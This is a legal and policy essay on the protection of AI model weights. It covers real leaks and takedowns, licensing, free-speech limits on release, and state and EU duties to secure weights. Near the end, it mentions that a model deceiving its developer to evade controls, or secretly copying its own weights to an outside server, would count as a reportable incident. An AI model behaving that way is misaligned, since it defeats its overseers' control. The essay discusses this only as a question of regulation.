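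The developer of llama-dl filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta does not seem to have taken the matter further, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report. Meta's notice briefly removed a convenient way to download the weights, but the torrent kept working. Meta eventually stopped sending notices.

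### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone posted the link on 4chan the same day. The model scored nearly as high as GPT-4 on one benchmark and used the prompt format of the French company Mistral. Users guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a Mistral model shrunk by storing its weights with less precision.

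Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the leaked model was Mistral's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. On the Hugging Face page, he suggested only that the poster "might consider attribution". The file was still up when VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* appeared, and another user had already published a version with the weights converted back to higher precision.

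Mistral probably had better claims than Meta, at least against the people responsible for the leak. It presumably had a contract with the customer, and Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, which may have helped to identify the source. But he also said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which a defendant would have cited against any trade secret claim. Mistral would also have had to sue a customer over an old model whose leak was bringing the company free publicity.

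A customer's or supplier's staff can also let outsiders use a model without leaking the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) quotes a security executive who thought that thousands of people at about 40 approved companies probably had access. A developer can shut out such users by closing the account, but this doesn't stop someone who has the weights.

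### Claude Code

The largest takedown among these cases concerned source code, where an owner's copyright claim is much firmer than in weights. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, on a public software registry. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage of nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly found it, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak did not include Anthropic's model weights.

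Anthropic had dealt with a smaller exposure of Claude Code in early 2025. Anthropic (2025) confirmed on the takedown form that GitHub had asked it to revise its notice, so GitHub does check whether a notice is complete.

In 2026 GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories after Anthropic complained about leaked Claude Code source code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) wrongly gives this figure as the number of notices. Some of the repositories had nothing to do with the leak. A developer known as Theo, for example, lost a fork that contained only a small edit of his own (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Anthropic then said that the takedown had reached more repositories than it intended, and reduced it to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. This withdrew the complaint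 against about 99% of the repositories. Early reports that GitHub had removed "thousands of copies" of the code, such as The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026), probably overstated the number of copies.

Even a strong copyright claim did not stop the leaked code from spreading. heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, which draws on Jenkins's post of 30 April, describes the takedowns as unsuccessful, so copies seem to have been circulating a month after the leak. It also reports that programmers had started a rewrite called Claw-Code. CPO Magazine warned that competitors could study the code and make their own derivatives, and said this was already happening on GitHub. A line-by-line translation of the leaked code could infringe copyright, but newly written code that only does the same things does not.

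Anthropic could also have considered a trade secret claim, even though it had published the code itself, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act can make someone liable for using a secret they learned through the owner's mistake. That person must have known, or had reason to know, about the mistake before materially changing their position, for example by building a product on the code. A competitor could hardly have claimed not to know, since a post about the leak had been viewed more than 30 million times. But the code had probably stopped being secret once so many people had read it.

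A takedown can achieve more for weights than for source code in one respect. Programmers who read Claude Code's source learned about an unreleased feature called Kairos, and they still know about it after deleting their copies. Nobody learns anything useful by reading a weights file, so a person who loses the file no longer has the model.

### Why hosts comply

A host has little reason to check whether a copyright claim is valid, because it keeps its immunity by following the notice procedure. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* says that keeping this protection is important to the company. In the introduction to its archive of notices, GitHub says it does not judge whether the claims have merit. Its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns owners that facts, "including data", generally have no copyright. That would be an obvious objection to a notice about weights, but GitHub still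 processed Meta's.

Sending a doubtful takedown notice also carries little legal risk. Section 512(f) of the US Copyright Act makes the sender liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes, but not for an honest mistake. Anthropic's takedown would therefore be illegal only if Anthropic knew, when it sent the notice, that it covered repositories that infringed no copyright. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called it illegal because it hit such repositories. A developer who claims copyright in weights is fairly safe from liability, because no American court has squarely decided whether copyright covers them.

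The people who receive notices often give in as well. To file a counter-notice, a user must give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, which someone who stole the file is unlikely to do. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post, reports that a free-software project removed all its modified Llama models in 2026 after a contractor for Meta wrote to it. Meta had released those models openly under a licence, so this was not a leak. If the account is accurate, Meta got the modified models removed without having to prove anything.

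When a user does object, the owner has to sue or see the material return. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’ After Take-Two Fails* reports that GitHub restored a repository because the games publisher Take-Two did not sue after a counter-notice in December 2025. An AI developer has a further reason not to sue, because losing would weaken every later notice about its weights. It may do better to keep sending notices and drop the few that people contest.

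The cases are therefore good evidence of what hosts do, but they provide almost no evidence of what a court would decide. They also overrepresent GitHub, because it publishes the notices it receives. Many requests to other hosts are probably never made public.

### An invented leak

In this invented example, a Californian developer keeps the weights of its best model secret. On a Friday night, a contractor copies the 1.5-terabyte file and shares it through BitTorrent. He posts the link on a forum under a false name. Three months later, a start-up in Rotterdam fine-tunes the model and sells access to it.

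BitTorrent has no central server from which anyone could delete the file. Each downloader fetches pieces from other users and passes on the pieces it already has. But nobody else can have the complete file until the contractor's computer has sent out every piece at least once. That takes about 33 hours over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, or about twenty minutes from a rented server with a ten-gigabit connection.

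### The first hour

The developer sends its most useful demand to the company that connects the contractor's computer to the internet. If he is using a rented server and the rental company switches it off before he has sent every piece of the model, other people are left with an incomplete copy, which is probably useless. The developer also writes to the forum that carries the link and to any website hosting a full copy.

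The developer's only formal tool in the United States is a copyright notice. The law requires hosts to act "expeditiously" but sets no deadline in hours. If the contractor's archive includes code or documentation that employees wrote, the developer can also list those files in the notice, as Anlatan did with its back-end code.

For a stolen trade secret, the developer can only ask American hosts to apply their own rules. It can do more in the EU, where the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires hosts to accept notices about any kind of illegal content. That can include stolen trade secrets. However, a notice gives the host legal knowledge of the illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. An announcement by the developer that its weights had been stolen would help a host recognise it.

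A Californian company can't hold the European database right. A French developer could cite the right in its notice, but a host could hardly tell whether the claim was valid without legal analysis. Export controls give neither developer the right to demand anything. Both can report the theft to the police, who can treat it as a crime regardless of the export rules.

The developer can't yet demand anything from the contractor because it doesn't know who he is, but it can save its access logs before they expire. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) repeats GitHub's advice to replace exposed credentials immediately, which matters if the archive also contains passwords to other systems.

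### The first week

The developer now tries to identify the poster. Under section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner can, without suing anyone, get a court clerk to issue a subpoena ordering a host to name the user who posted infringing material. This works against a website that stores the file, but probably not against an internet provider that only carries the traffic, because a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled in 2003 that the section does not cover such providers. A developer that doesn't want to rely on copyright can file a trade secret suit against an unnamed defendant and ask the judge to order the provider to identify him.

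Once the developer knows the contractor's name, it can go to court quickly. When xAI sued a former engineer, his lawyer conceded a restraining order at a hearing five days after the complaint. A judge could order the contractor to stop uploading, hand over his devices and say who else has received the file. If he would destroy the evidence when warned, the developer could ask the court to order a seizure without telling him first.

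Someone who uploaded a copy to a model-hosting site may send a counter-notice. The developer must then sue within 10 to 14 business days to keep the file down. But the Supreme Court held in 2019 that the owner of an American work generally can't sue until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. For an extra fee, the Office aims to decide within five working days. It would probably refuse to register the weights, but the developer could still sue after a refusal.

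No company is building on the file yet, but the developer can write to those likely to, including cloud providers and marketplaces that sell access to models. The developer tells them that the weights are stolen and gives the file's hash so that they can recognise exact copies. A recipient who then uses the file while it is still secret risks liability under trade secret law. If thousands of people have downloaded the file by the end of the week, it has probably lost its trade secret protection.

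### The first year

After a counter-notice, the hosting site puts the file back unless the developer sues. If it sues, the court must decide whether copyright covers the weights, and a first ruling would probably take more than a year. In Europe, courts can order even an innocent host to stop serving a file. The directive that provides for this covers intellectual property such as copyright and the database right, but the European Commission does not count trade secrets among those rights.

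The contractor owes damages and may go to prison. He can't pay for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

The remaining possible defendant is the start-up in Rotterdam, which has customers and a known address. A Dutch court could grant a copyright injunction despite the start-up's good faith, but only if it found that the weights have an author. A Californian owner cannot rely on the database right. Trade secret law would help if the start-up had bought the file from the contractor before he posted it, knowing that he had stolen it. But the start-up downloaded the file three months later, when the weights were public, so it has probably not broken that law. The US government might add the start-up to its Entity List for its own reasons, but the developer would get no money from that.

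An expert could compare the two sets of weights and easily prove that the start-up's model came from the stolen file. The developer would still need a court to recognise copyright in the weights before it could stop the start-up from selling access.

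## What a developer keeps and gives up by releasing weights

A developer that publishes its own weights ends up in much the same legal position as one whose weights have leaked. The weights are no longer a trade secret, and they may not be protected by copyright. But the developer chooses when to release them and can attach terms to the download.

A developer that publishes its weights permanently loses trade secret protection for the file, but not for unpublished training data, methods or later versions. Copyright and the European database right would continue, if they cover weights. Most American export controls stop applying to the file, and authors can search it for memorised copies of their works. The developer keeps its trademark, so it can stop others from passing off altered models as its own. It has to rely on the licence for almost everything else.

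### Why an open-source licence needs copyright

An open-source licence works because copyright law forbids copying without permission. The licence gives everyone permission on conditions such as keeping the author's name on each copy. Someone who breaks the conditions has no permission and so infringes copyright.

The leading American case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote free software for controlling model trains. A company copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the credits that the licence required. The trial court saw this as a breach of contract at most and refused an injunction. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the credits were a condition of the permission to copy, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement.

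If nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, people who download them need no permission to copy them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley conclude that this makes a traditional open-source licence "relatively meaningless". This matters most for copyleft licences, which require anyone who publishes a modified version to use the same terms.

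A developer who uses a permissive licence has much less to lose if courts decide that copyright does not protect weights, because the licence imposes few conditions. Under the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, people who pass on the work must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence is useful to them however courts rule, because it gives them the developer's assurance that it will not sue.

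### Who has agreed to the terms

Even without copyright, a licence can still be a contract. Anyone downloading Meta's Llama models from the official page has to click to accept the terms, and American courts usually enforce such agreements. They are more sceptical of terms that a website only links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms he had never read, although every page of the shop's website linked to them.

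Contracts bind only the people who make them. If a student accepts Meta's terms, downloads a model and uploads a copy elsewhere without the terms, a company that downloads that copy has not agreed to them. Meta could sue the student for failing to pass the terms on, but the student can hardly pay for any harm the company causes. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. They add that courts dislike attempts to make contractual restrictions follow information from one holder to the next.

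A developer that sues someone who clicked "accept" still has to prove a loss, which is difficult when it gives the file away. Proving a loss is easier if the licence leads to a payment. For example, Moonshot AI requires large companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to Kimi K3, so it could claim the fee it would have charged them.

The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to harass people, yet many people have used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over this. The San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that offered such images, but under public law, which applies whether or not the operators had accepted a licence.

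Legislators can also strengthen a licence. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the system's ability to label its output, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The statute imposes that duty, so it doesn't depend on copyright. It is less clear how the Act applies to someone who got the model from an unofficial copy and never had a licence.

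### When copyright law overrides the contract

An American developer with a valid contract may still face preemption, where federal law overrides state law. Contract law is state law, and Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims. Courts have disagreed for decades about how this affects contracts. Skadden's *district court adopts broad view* (2024) explains that courts usually look for an "extra element" that makes the claim different in kind from a copyright claim. They are split on whether a contractual promise counts as one.

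In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence restricting the use of data that it assumed copyright did not protect. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer version, whose licence banned commercial use, and sold access to the listings online. The court reasoned that a contract affects only the parties to it, whereas copyright affects everyone.

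The appeals court in New York took a different view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). The website Genius had transcribed song lyrics and banned visitors from copying them. When the lyrics appeared in Google's search results, Genius sued for breach of contract because it did not own them. The court dismissed the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law covers.

A San Francisco judge, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, had sued a company for copying and selling its users' public posts. Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve, an approach known as conflict preemption. He found that it would, because X had no exclusive rights in the posts and its terms would leave no room for fair use and restrict material that Congress had left free. In a guest post on Eric Goldman's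 blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, the law professor Guy Rub praises Alsup for asking the right question and notes that this approach let him avoid a series of decisions by his own appeals court that had allowed contract claims.

Henderson and Lemley apply these cases to AI licences, arguing that if Congress chose not to protect something, a company should not be able to create its own exclusive right through standard terms that it imposes on the public. They consider bans on training competing models the most vulnerable, because such bans restrict copying and adaptation. Bans on commercial use might survive, since they resemble a promise to pay, which courts usually enforce. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating people or writing malicious code, have the best chance of surviving because they serve purposes other than controlling copies.

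A developer could reply that its case looks much more like *ProCD* than like *Bright Data*. Like ProCD, it spent its own money making something that others can copy cheaply, whereas X, in *Bright Data*, was trying to control what its users had written. *Bright Data* is also the decision of a single trial judge, while many appeals courts have followed *ProCD*, and in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) another enforced a standard-form ban on reverse engineering. The legal blog Property, intangible (2024) calls that position "the widely accepted status quo for the last 20 years".

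The developer could use the authorship problem to argue against preemption. Section 301 applies only to works within the subject matter of copyright, and numbers that no person wrote may fall outside it. Henderson and Lemley point out that most courts have also applied preemption to facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. But facts and ideas usually appear in works that somebody wrote, while a weights file may have no author. This argument seems respectable, though it would not help before a judge who followed Alsup's approach.

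There is also a practical argument for enforcing conditions on published weights. If courts refuse, some developers will stop publishing, and the public will have less to copy. The judges in *ProCD* reasoned similarly that consumers would have had to pay more without the licence. This is a good argument for a clause that makes large companies pay, because developers may need the income to afford publication. It is much weaker for a ban on training rival models, which withholds one of the main benefits of open weights.

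Most American courts would probably enforce Moonshot's condition against a company that had clearly accepted it. It is much less certain that they would enforce a ban on training rival models. The bigger problem for a developer is people who never accepted the terms, because it has no contract to enforce against them, regardless of preemption.

Developers also have mixed feelings about winning such a case. According to *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024), on Heather Meeker's blog, terms against scraping have become even more common since AI developers began collecting training data from public sites. A ruling that made standard terms easier to enforce would help those sites against the developers.

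European law is more favourable to such contracts. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (C-30/14, 2015), a Dutch price-comparison site had copied flight data from Ryanair's website after ticking a box to accept its terms. The CJEU held that the Database Directive limits what the owner of a protected database can forbid by contract, but does not restrict the owner of an unprotected one. A developer whose weights fall outside the directive may therefore be freer to restrict their use by contract than one whose weights qualify, subject to national contract law. The developer still cannot enforce the terms against someone who never accepted them.

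### Permissive and restrictive licences

Most popular open-weight models come with few conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under the similar MIT licence. Another 17.8% had custom licences that restricted use of the model. Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate policy on prohibited uses.

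Of the 500 models, 75 had no explicit licence. People who copy those models may be infringing copyright if it covers weights, but are free to do as they like if it doesn't.

Some developers release weights under a permissive licence but also publish a list of forbidden uses. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, mostly under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has also published a usage policy for Qwen, but the download pages don't mention it. The researchers argue that the rights granted by Apache 2.0 are too broad to allow limits on use. A court would probably hold Alibaba to the licence, since that is what users saw.

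A model can also be subject to more than one licence. DeepSeek trained other companies' open models on its own model's answers and released the resulting small models under the MIT licence. The researchers note that the original models' licences also apply to them. Someone who sees only "MIT" on a model derived from Llama could overlook Meta's conditions.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 prohibits certain uses and requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to get Meta's permission. Meta also refuses to license the models to people and companies based in the EU, because Llama 4 can process images as well as text. The user threshold affects only a handful of Meta's largest rivals, while Moonshot's $20 million revenue threshold for Kimi K3 affects many more of the companies that might sell access to the model.

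Scale conditions are probably more effective than use conditions, even if no court enforces either. A large cloud company has lawyers, a reputation and a public list of the models it offers, and it would often rather pay than be the test case. The people whose misuse a developer most wants to prevent are less likely to care about the terms. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said this violated its terms, but it had no practical way to take the model back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that access to the weights matters more for governance than the legal terms attached to them.

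### Whether weak protection changes what developers do

A company that makes its money by selling access to its model has a strong reason to keep the weights closed. Trade secret protection is the only private right in weights that courts are likely to recognise, and publishing the weights ends it. Once a company has decided to publish, weak legal protection is a reason to choose a permissive licence, because restrictions put off honest users and do little to stop dishonest ones.

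There is little evidence that developers reason this way. The large share of permissive licences fits the argument, but some models may be popular because their licences are permissive. The sample also leaves out every developer that decided not to publish.

Meta has twice given up a restriction that was hard to enforce. After the original LLaMA leaked to people outside its list of approved researchers, Meta made the next version available to almost anyone, including most businesses. The Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban in Llama 3.1 and asked instead that the names of derived models begin with "Llama". The difficulty of enforcement may explain both changes, but Meta also wanted as many developers as possible to build on its models.

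Developers who release in stages usually have other reasons. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps during 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, because it worried about misuse. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only after launching the model, which gave it a short period as the only seller. In August 2025, xAI published Grok 2.5, which it had already replaced. Their head start gave Moonshot and xAI some of the benefits of an exclusive right without having to sue anyone.

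Comparing countries would give better evidence, but this isn't possible because no country has clearly recognised copyright in weights. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) also point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that companies like Meta can stop releasing models or tighten the licences of later ones at any time.

### Whether the government can forbid publication

A developer that wants to publish its weights may have to deal with the government as well as with people who copy them. In the United States, a ban on publication would raise the question of whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech.

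The closest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export strong encryption software, and posting it on the internet counted as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish his own encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him. It reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system was an unlawful "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent.

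*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order targeted its function.

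Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms and discuss them with one another, whereas nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They compare weights to object code because both instruct a machine, and they believe the *Bernstein* court declined to protect object code. That overstates the decision, because Bernstein's program was in source code and the panel expressly took no position on object code.

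The comparison with object code is still reasonable, but there are two good arguments for First Amendment protection of weights. Researchers study weights to find out how models work, so publishing the file communicates something to them. People also use models to write, and Mark and Scher themselves think the First Amendment probably protects the resulting text. A court might therefore treat a ban on weights like a restriction on printing presses, which can violate free speech even though a press expresses nothing.

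Even if weights are speech, the government could probably require approval before release. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor may review films in advance if it decides quickly, goes to court promptly and bears the burden of proof. Mark and Scher think a similar system for AI models would probably be constitutional, but that Congress would have to authorise it. They think a law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because it would directly stop scientists from publishing their ideas. The government might therefore be able to block the release of a model's weights but not the publication of a paper explaining how to train it.

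The US government has not tried to forbid developers from publishing weights. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies a framework for these voluntary reviews. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models, although the government might review those later if their abilities increase sharply. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

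The exemption has not ended the debate over restricting open weights. In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

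An American ban on releasing weights would not reach the most important publishers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. He cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The government could try to stop Americans from downloading Chinese weights, but that raises another constitutional problem. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it. If weights are speech, Americans may have a right to receive them even though the foreign publisher has no right to send them.

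### Four ways to release one model

Suppose a company in Boston has spent $30 million training a model that checks engineering drawings for mistakes. The company earns $10 million a year by selling access to the model and expects to replace it in 18 months. An aircraft maker wants to run the model on its own computers because its drawings are confidential, and several universities want to study the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes release options as a spectrum from fully closed to fully open, and the company is considering four points on that spectrum.

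| Choice | What the company can still enforce | Against whom | Can it undo the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service only | Trade secret rights and its terms of service | Thieves, people who knowingly receive stolen weights, and customers | Yes. It can withdraw the model or publish it later |
| Partner access under confidentiality | Trade secret rights and a negotiated contract | The same people, and the partners | Mostly. Partners must delete their copies, but a public leak is permanent |
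| Restricted licence | The licence as a contract, and its trademark | People who accepted the licence; for the trademark, anyone who misuses the name | No. It can change the terms only for later versions |
| Permissive licence | Its trademark, and little else | Anyone who misuses the name | No. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable |

If courts recognised copyright in weights, the company could also enforce it against anyone who copied the file without permission, whichever option it chose. Under the permissive licence, only people who broke its few conditions would lack permission. The company cannot hold the European database right because it is American.

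If a rival in Texas starts selling access to the same model, the company's legal position depends on which option it chose. Under the first two options, the rival must have got the weights from a thief or a careless partner. If the rival knew or should have known this, the company can ask for an injunction under trade secret law. Under a restricted licence, a rival that accepted a ban on commercial use when downloading from the official page has broken a contract that a court may enforce. If it used an unofficial copy without the terms, the company probably has no claim. Under a permissive licence, the rival has done nothing wrong.

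The second option suits the aircraft maker and the universities. The company can limit who sees the weights, require secure storage and demand proof of deletion when the project ends. Preemption is also less of a worry, because Judge Alsup distinguished standard terms from contracts negotiated by two sophisticated parties. A developer of more powerful models might not be free to choose its partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

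The company can make the model more open at any time, but it can't reverse that after publishing the weights. While the model earns $10 million a year, it makes sense to sell access and share the weights only with partners. When the replacement is ready, the old weights will be worth much less as a secret, so the company will lose little by publishing them. It could then use a permissive licence if it wants as many people as possible to build on the model. A restricted licence makes sense only if the company expects large customers to pay for an exception.

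## Legal duties to secure frontier weights

A developer that keeps its weights secret has a commercial reason to guard them. But a thief can also use a stolen model to hurt other people, and the developer doesn't bear that harm. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to protect their weights and report certain incidents. The laws mostly require developers to describe their security measures and then follow them. In all three states, a developer need not report the theft of its weights if nobody has yet been harmed.

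### Why owners guard weights too little

Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $500 million in lost sales and cost everyone else $5 billion, mostly through cyberattacks. A security upgrade costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 7% to 2%. It saves the developer an average of $25 million a year (5% of $500 million), so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. If we count everyone's losses, it saves an average of $275 million a year. Economists call a cost to other people an externality.

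Stronger property rights would not solve this problem. If copyright covered weights, the developer could recover more of its loss from a thief, which would give it slightly less reason to prevent the theft. The victims of the cyberattacks would get nothing from the copyright claim. They could sue the developer for careless security, but American courts seldom hold the victim of a theft liable for the thief's later crimes.

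The gap can also widen as a model ages. A developer loses little if someone steals a model it has already replaced, but the old model may still be good at writing malicious code.

The figures above are invented, and developers have other reasons to invest in security, such as their reputation and government contracts. The argument shows that a developer left to itself will tend to spend too little, but not by how much.

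Legislators have reasoned similarly. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported, though he was talking about AI regulation in general rather than stolen weights.

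### What the three states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that replaced much of its text with California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its rules on security frameworks and audits start a year later.

All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the repealed export-control entry. The main duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that the laws reach any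 developer whose models people in those states can use.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" this subject. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes slightly further, requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subject.

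None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security. A developer can be fined for breaking the promises in its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. A New York bill would require a state office to set minimum standards for frameworks, but LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows no action on it since it went to committee on 15 May.

The word "unreleased" is also unclear. It most naturally means weights that the developer has not published, which would include those of a chatbot already on sale. But the statutes also use "release date" for the day a model becomes available, so a developer could argue that the duty covers only models it hasn't launched. That reading makes little sense as policy, since losing the weights is no less dangerous after launch.

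### Theft without injury

In all three states, developers must report a "critical safety incident". The definition includes unauthorised access to, or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers its weights have been stolen therefore doesn't have to tell the state unless someone is killed or injured as a result. If a criminal gang used the stolen model to sabotage a hospital and a patient died, the developer would have to report the incident, but might not know that its model was involved.

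A separate rule requires developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule applies when "a critical safety incident" poses the risk, so it does not clearly cover a theft of weights by a dangerous thief. Such a theft is not a critical safety incident until it has injured someone.

Other parts of the definition don't require an injury. A developer must report harm from any of the catastrophes the laws list, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by the model that causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A model that secretly copied its own weights to an outside server would probably meet that test, so the states' reporting rules are stricter for a model's escape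 than for theft by a person.

New York originally planned a broader duty. The first version of the RAISE Act listed theft, inadvertent release and escape of weights as safety incidents, according to National Law Review. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that an event counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably have qualified immediately. The 2026 amendments replaced this test with California's injury requirement but kept New York's shorter reporting deadline. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

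New York could still require more reporting without another statute, because the amended act lets the responsible office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A requirement to report stolen weights might fit, although a developer could object that legislators deliberately removed that duty.

An employee may also reveal a theft. California and Illinois protect staff who manage these risks if they tell the authorities that the developer has broken the law, for example by ignoring its own framework. The original RAISE Act also protected such employees, but the amended version has no section on them.

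The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer in the earlier example would save $40 million a year by skipping the security upgrade. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty sections mention only large developers. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so someone hurt by a stolen model can't claim damages under these acts.

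### Article 55 and the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The chairs who drafted the security chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

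Article 55, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike the state laws, it requires the security itself to be adequate, so a developer can break it even if it does everything it promised. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the protection should last "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". It also mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms and servers.

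Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. A theft of weights that has caused no further harm probably falls outside this definition, unless the theft itself counts as serious harm to the developer's property.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap for companies that sign it. They promise to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has been injured. Such breaches expressly include the exfiltration of weights.

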